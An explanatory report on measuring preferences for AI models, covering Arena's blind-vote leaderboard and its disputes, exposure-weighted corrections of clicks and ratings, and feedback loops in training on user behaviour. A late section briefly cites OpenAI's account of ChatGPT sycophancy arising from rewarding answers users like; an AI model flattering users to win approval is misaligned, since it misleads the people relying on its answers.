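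Researchers can measure how much people care about a product by asking how much they would have to be paid to give it up, but the answer depends on what they would use instead. A person might need $100 to go a month without any AI assistant, but only $5 to switch from ChatGPT to Gemini. The $100 measures how much she values having an assistant, and the $5 measures how much she prefers ChatGPT to Gemini. Given the TikTok results, researchers would also have to specify whether other people were giving the product up.

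The payments people demand to give up a product are hard to compare, since $20 matters more to a student than to a surgeon. They also reflect everything a person would lose by going without it. An employee whose company requires Copilot might demand a large sum to give it up for a month, mainly because she wants to keep her job.

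## Blind-vote leaderboards for AI models

Survey answers partly reflect which assistants people already know. A blind-vote leaderboard avoids this problem by showing a person two answers to her own question and hiding which AI model wrote each until she has voted. The most influential one started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that consumers, investors and AI companies all treat such rankings as a credible sign of quality.

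A visitor types a prompt, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, that B is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The platform reveals the models' names only after the vote (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*).

### From votes to scores

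Ranking models by their share of wins would flatter any model that mostly met weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a single score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often each model wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400)).

Arena chooses the scores that best fit all the recorded votes. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, of their matches. Gaps near the top are usually smaller. Hays and colleagues report that in early 2026 the first-ranked model won 58% of its matches against the 20th, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points.

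The method can also rank two models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. But the scores are relative. Adding 500 to every score would change no prediction, so a high score shows that people like the model better than the others, not that they are satisfied with it.

### What blinding leaves in

A blind vote avoids several of the problems that keep usage logs from showing what people prefer. Both options are available and on the screen, neither is preselected, and the voter can't favour a company she admires. She actively chooses between two answers she has at least had the chance to read.

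Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, perhaps because their answers continued in a familiar style. Arena now adds a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry calculation to keep it out of the scores.

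The blinding is also imperfect, because voters can ask a model who made it. When Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) asked the anonymous models on the site this question for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, many consistently named a company.

Three larger sources of selection remain: people decide whether to visit the site and what to ask, and the platform decides which models answer. Visitors also vote on the spot, so someone who asks for a recipe votes before cooking it.

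### Who votes and what they ask

Singh and colleagues, who work at the AI company Cohere and several universities, report that Arena's visitors are disproportionately software developers. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. At the time of the study, the site also rejected prompts longer than 12,000 characters, which kept out people who wanted help with a long document.

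The mix of prompts can determine which model ranks higher, even if the models and voters' tastes stay the same. Suppose model X beats model Y 60% of the time on coding questions but only 45% of the time on everything else. X wins 52.5% of the votes and ranks higher if half the prompts are about coding, but wins 48% and ranks lower if only a fifth are.

The mix of prompts on Arena has changed considerably. English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025, while Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A single popular model can also change the mix by attracting its own users. In September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that the image generator nano-banana had attracted visitors who asked for pictures in a part of the site where the models could only describe them. LMArena had to filter those prompts out of the ranking.

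Separate rankings by language or task help readers whose own use matches one of them. Another solution is to recruit different voters. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena that the French government has run since October 2024. By February 2026 the arena had collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of the prompts were in French. In an older open dataset from Chatbot Arena's founders, French made up 1.5% of conversations.

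The users of compar:IA differ from Arena's, but they aren't a cross-section of France. Schools and universities use it widely, and natural science and education account for about a third of prompts. People also hesitate to paste in confidential work because the government may publish any prompt. The site collects no information about age or occupation, so nobody can reweight the votes to match the population. Termignon and colleagues accept this and call their ranking indicative.

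Any difference between the French ranking and Arena's could reflect taste, but voters on the two sites may also have judged different versions of what looks like the same model. Open-weight models on compar:IA at first ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's manner, while proprietary models usually came with one. Some of the companies that run the models for compar:IA may also use compressed versions without saying so.

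### Style and the Maverick episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models. One of them, Maverick, did very well on Arena, but voters had rated a different version from the one people could download. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta called the Arena version chat-optimised and said it was experimenting with various versions. Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid entering a different version, and Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental", but readers had no notice that the result didn't apply to the released model.

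LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that its experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It then published more than 2,000 of the battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental model consistently gave longer and more formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. In LMArena's test, the downloadable version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a social media post that ranks it 32nd.

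The voters were blind in both cases, so the votes are evidence that people preferred the experimental model's answers when they saw them. The reason is less clear. The two versions may have differed in more than style, and a longer answer may be better because it covers more. A randomised test of style would give voters the same content in two formats.

Arena tries to separate the two statistically, with a correction called style control. It adds the difference in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry calculation, roughly

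log-odds that A wins = difference in scores + w × difference in style,

and estimates the weight w from the votes. If A's answers are no better than B's but win 57% of the time because they are longer, the second term should account for the lead. The weakness is that the calculation can't tell padding from thoroughness. If long answers tend to win because they are more complete, style control takes away credit that the model deserved.

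A voter's liking for emoticons or a chatty answer is a real preference in the moment, but someone who enjoys that style in a two-minute test may find it tiresome after a few weeks of using it at work. Arena has also begun to rank models without new votes, using AutoEvals, which it introduced in July 2026. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, AutoEvals use reward models, programs that predict which answer people would prefer based on millions of past votes. Unless Arena corrects for style there too, the predictions will probably reflect whatever weight voters gave to length and layout.

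### Private testing

When the Maverick episode drew attention to the testing of unreleased models, Singh and colleagues were already investigating it. They combined data on 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. By sampling battles on the site between January and March 2025, they also found that companies were testing several unreleased versions of a model at once, under code names. Meta had 27 such variants in the month before Llama 4 came out, and Google had 10. Some attributions may be wrong, because they rely on the models' descriptions of themselves.

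A company could look at the variants' results privately and release whichever did best, and the other scores never appeared. Singh and colleagues argue that this inflates the winner's score and that only a few favoured companies knew they could do it. They disclose that some of them had submitted Cohere's models to the leaderboard and that this prompted the study.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the charge of favouritism. LMArena says that any provider could submit as many variants as its system had room for, that big companies submit more because they build more, and that it published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. It adds that it has helped Cohere test nine models since the start of 2025, more than it has for xAI or OpenAI. But it also promises to "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that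 smaller developers could easily have missed this option.

The size of the advantage from testing multiple variants is also disputed. In one passage, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated advantage of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but in another it reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that the simulation simply drew numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. In LMArena's own simulation, based on real Arena data, the best of 50 identical variants gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

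### The best of 27

Suppose a company submits 27 identical variants of a model, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, which is plausible after about 1,000 votes. The scores will differ only by chance, and the highest will on average be about two standard errors, or 20 points, above the variants' true score.

| Identical variants tested | Average excess of the best, standard error 10 | Average excess of the best, standard error 5 |
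|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks as votes accumulate. For 50 variants and a standard error of 5, the table gives 11 points, which matches LMArena's figure.

LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the excess, because the winner's luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to new ones. If the winner collected 1,000 votes in testing and 2,000 after release, and Arena pools them, the excess falls from 20 points to about 7. If Arena counts only the new votes, the excess is zero on average.

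But real variants also differ in their true appeal to Arena voters. Suppose the standard deviation of that appeal is 15 points. The best of 27 variants will then look about 36 points better than the average one. About 11 of those points are luck and will disappear with fresh votes from the same public. The other 25 will remain, because Arena voters do prefer this variant.

LMArena sees nothing wrong with that second part, and *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical note on the simulation, argues that helping to select the best model "is part of a benchmark's job". That is a good argument if Arena's voters resemble the people who will use the model. But if half of the variation in appeal comes from traits that only Arena's voters like, about 12 of the 25 points will carry over to everyone else. Companies that test one variant also compete against companies that test 27, so the ranking partly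 reflects who searched harder for what these voters like.

The same reasoning explains why the two simulated figures are so far apart. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires their measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 from 20 variants requires about 27. Checking either figure would require the private scores.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site, submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. They did, and a 17-point gap is unremarkable for scores this uncertain. But that uncertainty is also why submitting twice helps a developer if readers look only at the rank. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them,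 and chance is less likely to explain that whole gap.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address the choice among variants. He asked for a footnote beside each top model with the number of variants its maker had tried and their scores, so that readers could do the calculation above themselves. He also quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who suggested looking at OpenRouter's token rankings instead, though those reflect price and workload as well as preference.

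### Uneven sampling and removals

Arena also decides how often voters see each model. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable.

Uneven sampling doesn't by itself push a score up or down. A model that appears ten times as often gets a more precise score, and the Bradley–Terry calculation adjusts for the strength of its opponents. Removing models is more of a problem, because a removed model keeps a score based on the questions people asked while it was active. If it was good at Russian and was removed before the Russian prompts came in, its score is lower than today's visitors would give it. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, including 80% of proprietary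 models and 88% of open-weight ones, although LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired.

In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues retired one halfway through while the mix of tasks was changing, and the order of all four changed. They chose the win rates to make the effect visible, so the simulation doesn't measure how far Arena's own ranking has drifted.

Companies whose models appear more often also receive more of the visitors' prompts. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave 40.9% for open models as a group. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. The paper puts fully open-source models at 8.9% and models with open weights at another 29.7%, for a total of nearly 39%.

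### Training on Arena data

To measure how much training on Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

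| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge didn't improve. If Arena's voters had produced the same win rates, the gain would have been about 200 points.

LMArena points out that no humans voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues relied on a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard results and Arena's rankings. That correlation comes from comparing models in general, and it may be weaker for models trained on material from the same source as the test. So the direction of the effect is more credible than its size, and the 200 points are an upper-end guess.

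The experiment also doesn't show whether the gain is a distortion. Singh and colleagues interpret it as overfitting, meaning that the model learned the peculiarities of the test. But Arena prompts come from real people, so training on them may have made the model better at answering real people. MMLU can't measure that improvement because it is a multiple-choice test. A blind vote among people who had never used Arena would be a better check.

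Companies with recent Arena data have a further advantage because some prompts repeat from one month to the next. Of the prompts Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

### Arena's rules since the dispute

LMArena changed several rules. In its reply, it promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. By September 2025, under its policy (LMArena, 2025), any model tested before release had a preliminary score until it received "enough" fresh votes, and a public list recorded every retired model.

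The sampling rule also changed. In 2025 a model's chance of appearing rose with its score. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, all public models typically have an equal chance, with exceptions such as new or leading models. The policy also lets a company show a score at launch for a model that people can use only on Arena, if the company confirms in writing that it will release the same model to the public within two weeks. Arena removes the score if the released model is different. The experimental Maverick would have broken this rule.

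Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which was in force in October 2026, still lets companies test multiple variants before release, with no fixed limit, learn the results privately, and choose among them. It doesn't require companies to disclose how many variants they tried. The preliminary label addresses the luck in the winning score, but readers still can't tell how much of the rest of the score came from testing variants to find what Arena voters like.

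### Near-copies and close races

A developer can benefit from luck without private tests by openly entering several copies of one model. Each copy receives its own votes, so each has a separate chance of ranking first. Hays and colleagues prove that this helps under fairly general conditions, even if voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, as long as the entered model has a realistic but uncertain chance of winning.

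The proposed remedy is to make developers rank their own models in advance. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose Cohere had ranked the first of its two identical models above the second. If the first scored 1,052 and the second 1,069, both would get 1,052. If the scores were reversed, the first would keep its 1,069. Either way, the first copy gets the score it would have had alone, so entering the second doesn't raise Cohere's best score. The method doesn't cover variants that a company tests and drops before the ranking starts.

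The Bradley–Terry model also underestimates how often the better of two closely related models wins. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. Unrelated models differ in many ways, so voters choose between them partly by taste. Related models differ in fewer ways, and those differences usually favour the better model.

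For two versions of the same model, the effect was equivalent to multiplying the gap in scores by 1.37, which raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. The multiplier falls to about 1.2 if ties count. Correcting for the effect hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, but it matters more to a company deciding whether its new version beats the old one. That company should look at the votes between the two versions instead of subtracting their scores.

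Close races at the top depend on very few votes. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched a set of 57,477 Arena votes for the most influential ones. Removing five of these, or reversing three, put a different model in first place, whereas randomly chosen changes barely moved the overall ranking. A first place that three votes can overturn is really a tie. Producing a statistically clear new order took 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets.

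The result is more worrying if someone is trying to cheat, since a manipulator also chooses votes carefully. Ordinary readers can address the problem by ignoring small differences in rank. Arena now publishes a range beside each rank, showing the best and worst places the model could hold given all the models' margins of error. If two models' ranges overlap, Arena considers them tied, but it still sorts the list by the single best estimate, and press releases will quote the top line.

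### Voters who become harder to please

All these scores compare models with one another. Only the "both are bad" button records whether voters found the answers acceptable, and Chen and colleagues used it to test whether voters' standards had changed. They analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that did not change during that period. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

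The share rose at a similar rate among returning voters, identified by their network addresses, which suggests that the change did not come mainly from new, more critical visitors. The rise also remained after adjustment for language, topic and difficulty. Harder questions could still explain part of it, because the public log has no prompt text and the adjustment may have missed some changes in the questions.

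The better model in each pair kept winning the same share of decisive votes in 2024. People had raised their standards but had not changed their minds about which answer was better, which is reassuring for a leaderboard that depends only on comparisons.

Models can improve on the leaderboard without visitors becoming more satisfied. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet over the same period, the share of battles in which visitors rejected both answers rose from 19.4% to 20.6%.

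## Correcting logged choices for exposure

Arena picks the answers that each voter sees, so it can adjust for how often each model appeared. But most usage logs come from services that show people whatever they seem likely to click. Statisticians try to correct for this by estimating how likely each opinion or choice was to be recorded, then giving more weight to those that were less likely to be.

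### Ratings missing for a reason

Yahoo's internet radio service LaunchCast let listeners rate the current song from one to five stars and use their ratings to influence what it played next. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2006 study in which listeners also rated ten songs picked at random from a pool of 1,000.

The random songs got four or five stars far less often than the songs the same listeners had rated in normal use. In about 1,700 cases, a listener had rated the same song on both occasions, and the two ratings mostly agreed, so the difference came from which songs people had rated rather than from harsher rating in the study.

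Because the random ratings show how common each opinion was, Marlin and colleagues could estimate the chance that an opinion reached the log:

chance for v stars = share of all listener–song pairs with a logged v-star rating / share of all pairs in which the listener would give v stars.

| Listener's opinion of the song | Chance that the log contains it |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
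| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
| 5 stars | 22.5% |

Suppose a log contains 45 five-star ratings and 14 one-star ratings. Dividing each count by the chance that an opinion of that kind is logged gives 45 / 0.225 = 200 five-star opinions and 14 / 0.014 = 1,000 one-star opinions. One-star opinions are therefore five times as common as five-star opinions among all listeners, even though the log contains about three times as many five-star ratings.

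Part of the gap arose because people chose what to rate. In a questionnaire, 94% said they would "very often" rate a song they loved, compared with 37% for a song they felt neutral about. But 78% said the same about songs they hated, so reluctance to rate bad songs can't explain why the log had so few one-star ratings. More likely, listeners had steered their stations away from those songs and seldom heard them.

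The correction reduced the average error in predicting how people would rate the random songs from 1.21 stars, for a model that ignored why ratings were missing, to 0.71, for a model that used the chances in the table. Those chances came from only 400 listeners, who had rated 4,000 random songs between them, but this small random sample supplied information that the far larger log lacked. When the model had to adjust the chances itself, it still beat the uncorrected version but did much worse than with the fixed chances, because it treated almost all the missing ratings as two-star opinions.

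A fixed deduction from every average rating would not have worked as well. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) examines 2,361 Yahoo listeners who had each rated at least 20 songs of their own choosing. Their most common rating for those songs was one star, followed by five. For randomly assigned songs, one star was again the most common, and each higher rating was less common than the one below it. When these active raters chose which songs to rate, they disproportionately chose songs they felt strongly about, which left too few ratings in the middle of the scale.

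### Weighting clicks

Clicks are harder to correct than ratings, because a missing click may mean that a person disliked the result or that she never looked at it. The usual solution is to assume that a click requires both examination and liking, and that examination depends only on the result's position:

P(click) = P(examined at this position) × P(liked | examined).

If a system shows a result n times, and users examine it with probability p and like it with probability r, they will click it about n × p × r times. "Like" here means only that the result looked good enough to click on the spot. Counting each click as 1/p clicks gives n × r, which no longer depends on position. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting, with p as the propensity.

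Suppose a search engine shows the same two results 1,000 times. Users examine the top one 80% of the time and click it 400 times. They examine the second 20% of the time and click it 150 times. The corrected rates are

top result: 400 / (1,000 × 0.8) = 50%

second result: 150 / (1,000 × 0.2) = 75%.

The top result gets more than twice as many clicks as the second, but people who examine the second are more likely to want it. This conclusion depends heavily on the 20% figure.

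| Assumed chance that users examine the second result | Its corrected rate | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | Second |
| 20% | 75% | Second |
| 25% | 60% | Second |
| 30% | 50% | Tie |
| 40% | 37.5% | Top |

An error of ten percentage points is enough to remove the second result's lead. The order depends only on the ratio between the two propensities. The second result ranks ahead if users examine the top one more than about 2.7 times (400/150) as often as the second.

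Weighting also increases random error. Even if both propensities are exactly right, the margin of error is about 4 points for the top result and 11 for the second, because each click on the second counts five times. At a position that users examine 1% of the time, one accidental click would count as 100 clicks.

In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) adapted the method to training search engines and tested it on simulated clicks. The weighted version did worse than an uncorrected one, which ignored position bias, when there were few clicks, but came close to a system trained on complete relevance judgments when there were many. The uncorrected version hardly improved as the data grew. Setting a minimum propensity, so that no click could count too heavily, helped when data were scarce. Overestimating small propensities did less harm than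 underestimating them. In the example, assuming a propensity of 30% instead of 20% wrongly produces a tie, but assuming 10% gives the second result an impossible rate of 150%.

Mistaken clicks do not, on average, change the corrected order of results if people make them equally often at every position. Trust in the search engine's ranking is a more serious problem. People who click the top result out of trust have examined it, so dividing clicks by the examination rate does not remove the effect of their trust.

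Weighting can't correct for an option that nobody saw, because its clicks and its propensity are both zero and the correction becomes 0/0. Joachims and colleagues therefore require a propensity above zero for every result that a user would want. An analyst can still guess from similar options that people did see, but the guess assumes that the options are similar enough, and collecting more data in the same way won't test that assumption.

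### Where the propensities come from

The simplest way to measure position bias is to shuffle the whole list, as Expedia did for some of its customers. But this gives people poor results, and Demsyn-Jones (2022), in *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine*, points out that users who realise the order is random may stop trusting it. The experiment would then measure different behaviour from what the ordinary log records.

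Swapping two results disturbs the list less. If people click a page in 40% of showings when it is at the top and in 10% when a random swap has moved it to second place, they must examine second place a quarter as often, since the page is the same. Joachims and colleagues did this for a week on a search engine for scientific articles, swapping the top result with one from a random place among the first 21. They estimated that people examined the least-examined position about 12% as often as the top one. The swaps make search worse for people whose best result moves far down the page, a problem that *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) also raises.

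Thumbtack, a website for hiring plumbers, cleaners and other professionals, therefore mostly swapped professionals in neighbouring positions. Half its visitors always saw the normal order. For each of the others, it chose one of 11 pairs of positions and swapped the two professionals in those positions. Demsyn-Jones, who worked on the project, reports that the share of visitors who contacted a professional was about 0.5% lower in the half with swaps, a difference small enough to be due to chance. To compare first place with third, the company multiplied the ratio for first and second by the ratio for second and third, so errors can accumulate further down the list.

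The swaps showed that position mattered much less than Thumbtack had estimated from its older logs. In those logs, professionals near the top had received more contacts partly because they were better matches. Thumbtack had attributed the whole difference to position, so it had given too much credit for contacts at the bottom of the list.

Many companies can avoid deliberate swaps because they already test several ranking systems at once. The same page may be second in one system and fifth in another, and *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* treats these differences as swaps. This doesn't make results any worse for users. The method works only if the choice of system has nothing to do with what each user wants. That condition fails if, say, one system handles most of the difficult searches. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018)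 extends the idea to propensities that vary with the context of a search, since people may read further down the page for some searches than for others.

Interleaving compares two rankings without propensities. The site merges them into one list, typically by taking the best remaining result from each in turn and tossing a coin to decide which goes first. It then counts the clicks on each ranking's results. Neither ranking gets better positions on average, so the counts show which one people prefer to click, though not how much they like a particular result. Everybody in the test gets some results from the worse ranking. Joachims and colleagues used interleaving to test a ranking trained on three weeks of weighted clicks from the scientific search engine, which significantly beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking.

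A small random holdout shows a few users options chosen purely by chance. This worsens those users' experience the most, as the LaunchCast listeners' low ratings for random songs suggest. But it can give every option a propensity above zero, including options the service would never have shown. LaunchCast's holdout did this only in part, because it drew only from songs that already had at least 500 ratings.

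### Baidu's search logs

Researchers have mostly tested these corrections on simulated users who behave as the corrections assume. In 2022, the Chinese search engine Baidu made a harder test possible by releasing records of 1.2 billion search sessions, along with experts' relevance ratings for the results of about 7,000 searches. The team that released the data found that four standard corrections did no better overall than ignoring position bias.

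Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected that flaws in the original experiment had caused this. In that experiment, a random order had scored higher than every system, and the position-bias figures had been copied from a software library instead of estimated for Baidu. The researchers cleaned the data, re-estimated the position bias and retrained the systems. The table shows how well the rankings matched the experts' ratings, with higher scores for putting relevant pages near the top.

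| Training method | Ignoring position bias | Correcting for it |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66 |
| Compares the whole list | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Compares the whole list, with a different formula (LambdaRank) | 8.23 | 8.22 |

For comparison, a random order scored 6.69. The choice of training method mattered much more than the correction. When Hager and colleagues used clicks to train language models from scratch, the corrections had larger effects but did not consistently help. The best language model scored 8.48 without any correction, and the two corrections they tried with the same method lowered the score to 7.80 and 7.45. BM25, a decades-old formula based on matching words, scored 9.54, higher than every system trained on clicks.

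A lack of position bias can't be the reason, since four ways of estimating the bias all showed that it was strong. Every correction that could be tested also improved click prediction. That doesn't prove the corrections recovered what users wanted, because a system that knows people click near the top will predict clicks better even if it learns little about the pages.

Hager and colleagues consider several other explanations. Users may behave in more complicated ways than the model allows, for example by responding to neighbouring results. The training data covered only the top ten results, while experts also judged pages from much further down. Only 13% of the experts' searches appeared in the training data. Baidu's own ranking was already strong, which leaves less to learn from clicks on it. Pages changed position for reasons the researchers couldn't observe, rather than through random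 swaps, so the estimated propensities may be wrong.

Experts and users may also prefer different pages, because an expert rates a page for a typical person who types those words, whereas the user knows why she typed them. If that explains the result, the corrections may have recovered users' preferences better than the scores suggest. A fairer test would show users the corrected ranking and check whether they do better with it.

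Thumbtack ran such a test. After it used the swap results to correct each professional's past contact rate, the share of visitors who contacted someone rose by 1.6% relative to the old ranking, and the share who found a match rose by 1.7%. Weighting the contacts used in training then brought further gains of 0.7% and 0.9%, which are less certain. Both new rankings included other changes, so the corrections may account for only part of the gains. Still, Thumbtack had measured its propensities with real random swaps and judged success by what customers did. Both differences could help explain why its results look better than Baidu's.

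### Choice models that allow for the competition

Examination rates don't account for the other options on the screen. Suppose people choose film X half the time when the alternative is Y, and 80% of the time when it is Z. X's pick rate will be close to 80% if the service usually pairs it with Z, and close to 50% if the service usually pairs it with Y. A choice model compares each pick with the options shown beside it, so in both cases it can be used to estimate that X is about as appealing as Y and more appealing than Z.

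Krause and Oosterhuis designed their method, which learns from the data how people choose, partly for this problem. They tested it on 500 simulated users who picked from menus of four items. In one experiment, they showed 25 items almost twice as often as the others. The extra exposure changed those items' average estimated rank by less than one place, both with their model and with two standard ones.

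Changing which other items were shown distorted the rankings more. They showed 25 items alongside either only the most popular fifth of the catalogue or only the least popular fifth. A perfect method would rank the 25 the same in both cases. The most common standard model moved them by up to 6.4 places on average, depending on how the simulated users made choices, and by 1.3 places even when its assumptions were correct. The new method moved them by at most 1.6 places.

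The simulation gave the model up to 500 choices per user and a complete record of every menu, but many real services don't record which options each person saw.

Zhang and colleagues change the training data instead. They build a network of related items from Meta's records and generate artificial user histories by moving at random from one item to the next. These histories contain no list positions, so a system trained on them can't learn to favour items because they were listed first. With one standard recommender, training on artificial histories instead of real ones raised the share of relevant items among its top 100 suggestions by 130%. But the network comes from logged behaviour, so removing positions doesn't reveal tastes that people never had a chance to act on.

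### One answer and one default

An AI assistant usually gives a person one answer from one model. Position weighting works for the parts of an assistant that resemble search, such as a list of links or suggested questions. It helps little with the answer itself, because the answer shown has a propensity close to one and every other answer has a propensity of zero.

Random assignment carries over much better. Suppose a company randomly sends 90% of questions to a fast model and 10% to a slow one. Out of 10,000 questions, users find 4,500 of the fast model's answers useful and 700 of the slow model's. Dividing these counts by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 5,000 and 7,000, so the slow model would have been useful more often if both had answered every question. The company set these propensities itself, so it doesn't have to estimate them.

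A router like the one OpenAI launched with GPT-5 makes correcting for exposure harder. If it sends every difficult question to the slow model, the fast model has a propensity of zero for difficult questions, and no correction can show how people would have liked its answers. Sending a random 2% of difficult questions to the fast model would solve this, as long as the analyst compares the models separately for each kind of question. Each of those answers would count 50 times, so the company would need a lot of them, and some people would get worse answers than the slow model would have given them.

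The company also needs to know which answers people found useful. If it relies on ratings that users volunteer, it faces LaunchCast's problem again, even if it randomises the model. Asking a random sample of users helps only if most of them reply.

Two models' answers are harder to interleave than two lists of links. A company could alternate the models between conversations, but a person who has adapted her questions to one model may find the other worse for that reason. Showing two answers side by side in random order is closer to a swap and gives both answers a known chance of each position, but it requires the user to read more.

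Some users pick their AI model from a menu. Choice models suit this setting, provided the company logs which AI models each user could select. Dividing GPT-4o's 0.1% share of users by the proportion who could choose it, as in the section on usage figures, is a crude form of inverse propensity weighting. The result covers only subscribers, and extending it to free users assumes they have the same tastes.

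Even for subscribers, the correction accounts only for access. The examination model has no term for people who see the menu and keep the default anyway. To estimate the default's effect, a company could randomly assign new users different default models and keep those defaults in place for months. This would also capture habits that a test of single answers would miss, though some users would spend those months with a model that suits them less. Outside researchers could use the resulting log only if the company published the probability of assigning each default.

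## User behaviour as a training signal for AI systems

An analyst who finds a flaw in a usage log can correct the log and repeat the calculation. The flaw is harder to undo once a developer has trained a model on the log. It then affects the answers people see, and their reactions to those answers go into the next log.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how behaviour becomes a training signal for ChatGPT. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the company scores them on several measures, including whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Users cannot rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers often train a reward model to predict their ratings.

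At every step from a person's behaviour to the next model, something drops out of the data.

| Step | What the data miss |
|---|---|
| People use the assistant | People who have never tried it, can't get it or have left |
| It shows them an answer | How they would have liked a different answer |
| Some of them react | The opinions of people who stay silent |
| The developer turns reactions into a reward | Anything about an answer that the chosen reaction doesn't reflect |
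| The next model answers | Reactions to the kinds of answer that training has made rare |

A change can look more popular than it is when users who dislike it leave. Suppose an assistant with 1,000 users adopts a chattier tone that 700 of them like and 300 dislike, and half of those who dislike it leave each month. Approval rises from 70% to 82% after one month (700 of 850) and 90% after two (700 of 775), although nobody has changed their mind. A developer who trains on the ratings might then make the model even chattier. The developer could notice the problem from the falling number of users, unless new users replaced those who left.

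### An urn with two equal options

A simple model shows how far chance alone can drive such a feedback loop. Options A and B are equally good, and an urn starts with one ball for each. A ball is drawn at random, then put back along with another of the same kind, and this is repeated. Each draw stands for a person who takes whatever the system shows her, and the extra ball stands for the prominence that option gains as a result.

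After two draws, the chances are

A twice: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

each once: 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3

B twice: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

After n draws, each possible total for A, from 0 to n, has probability 1/(n + 1). A's share eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. There is a 40% chance that one of the two options ends up with more than 80%.

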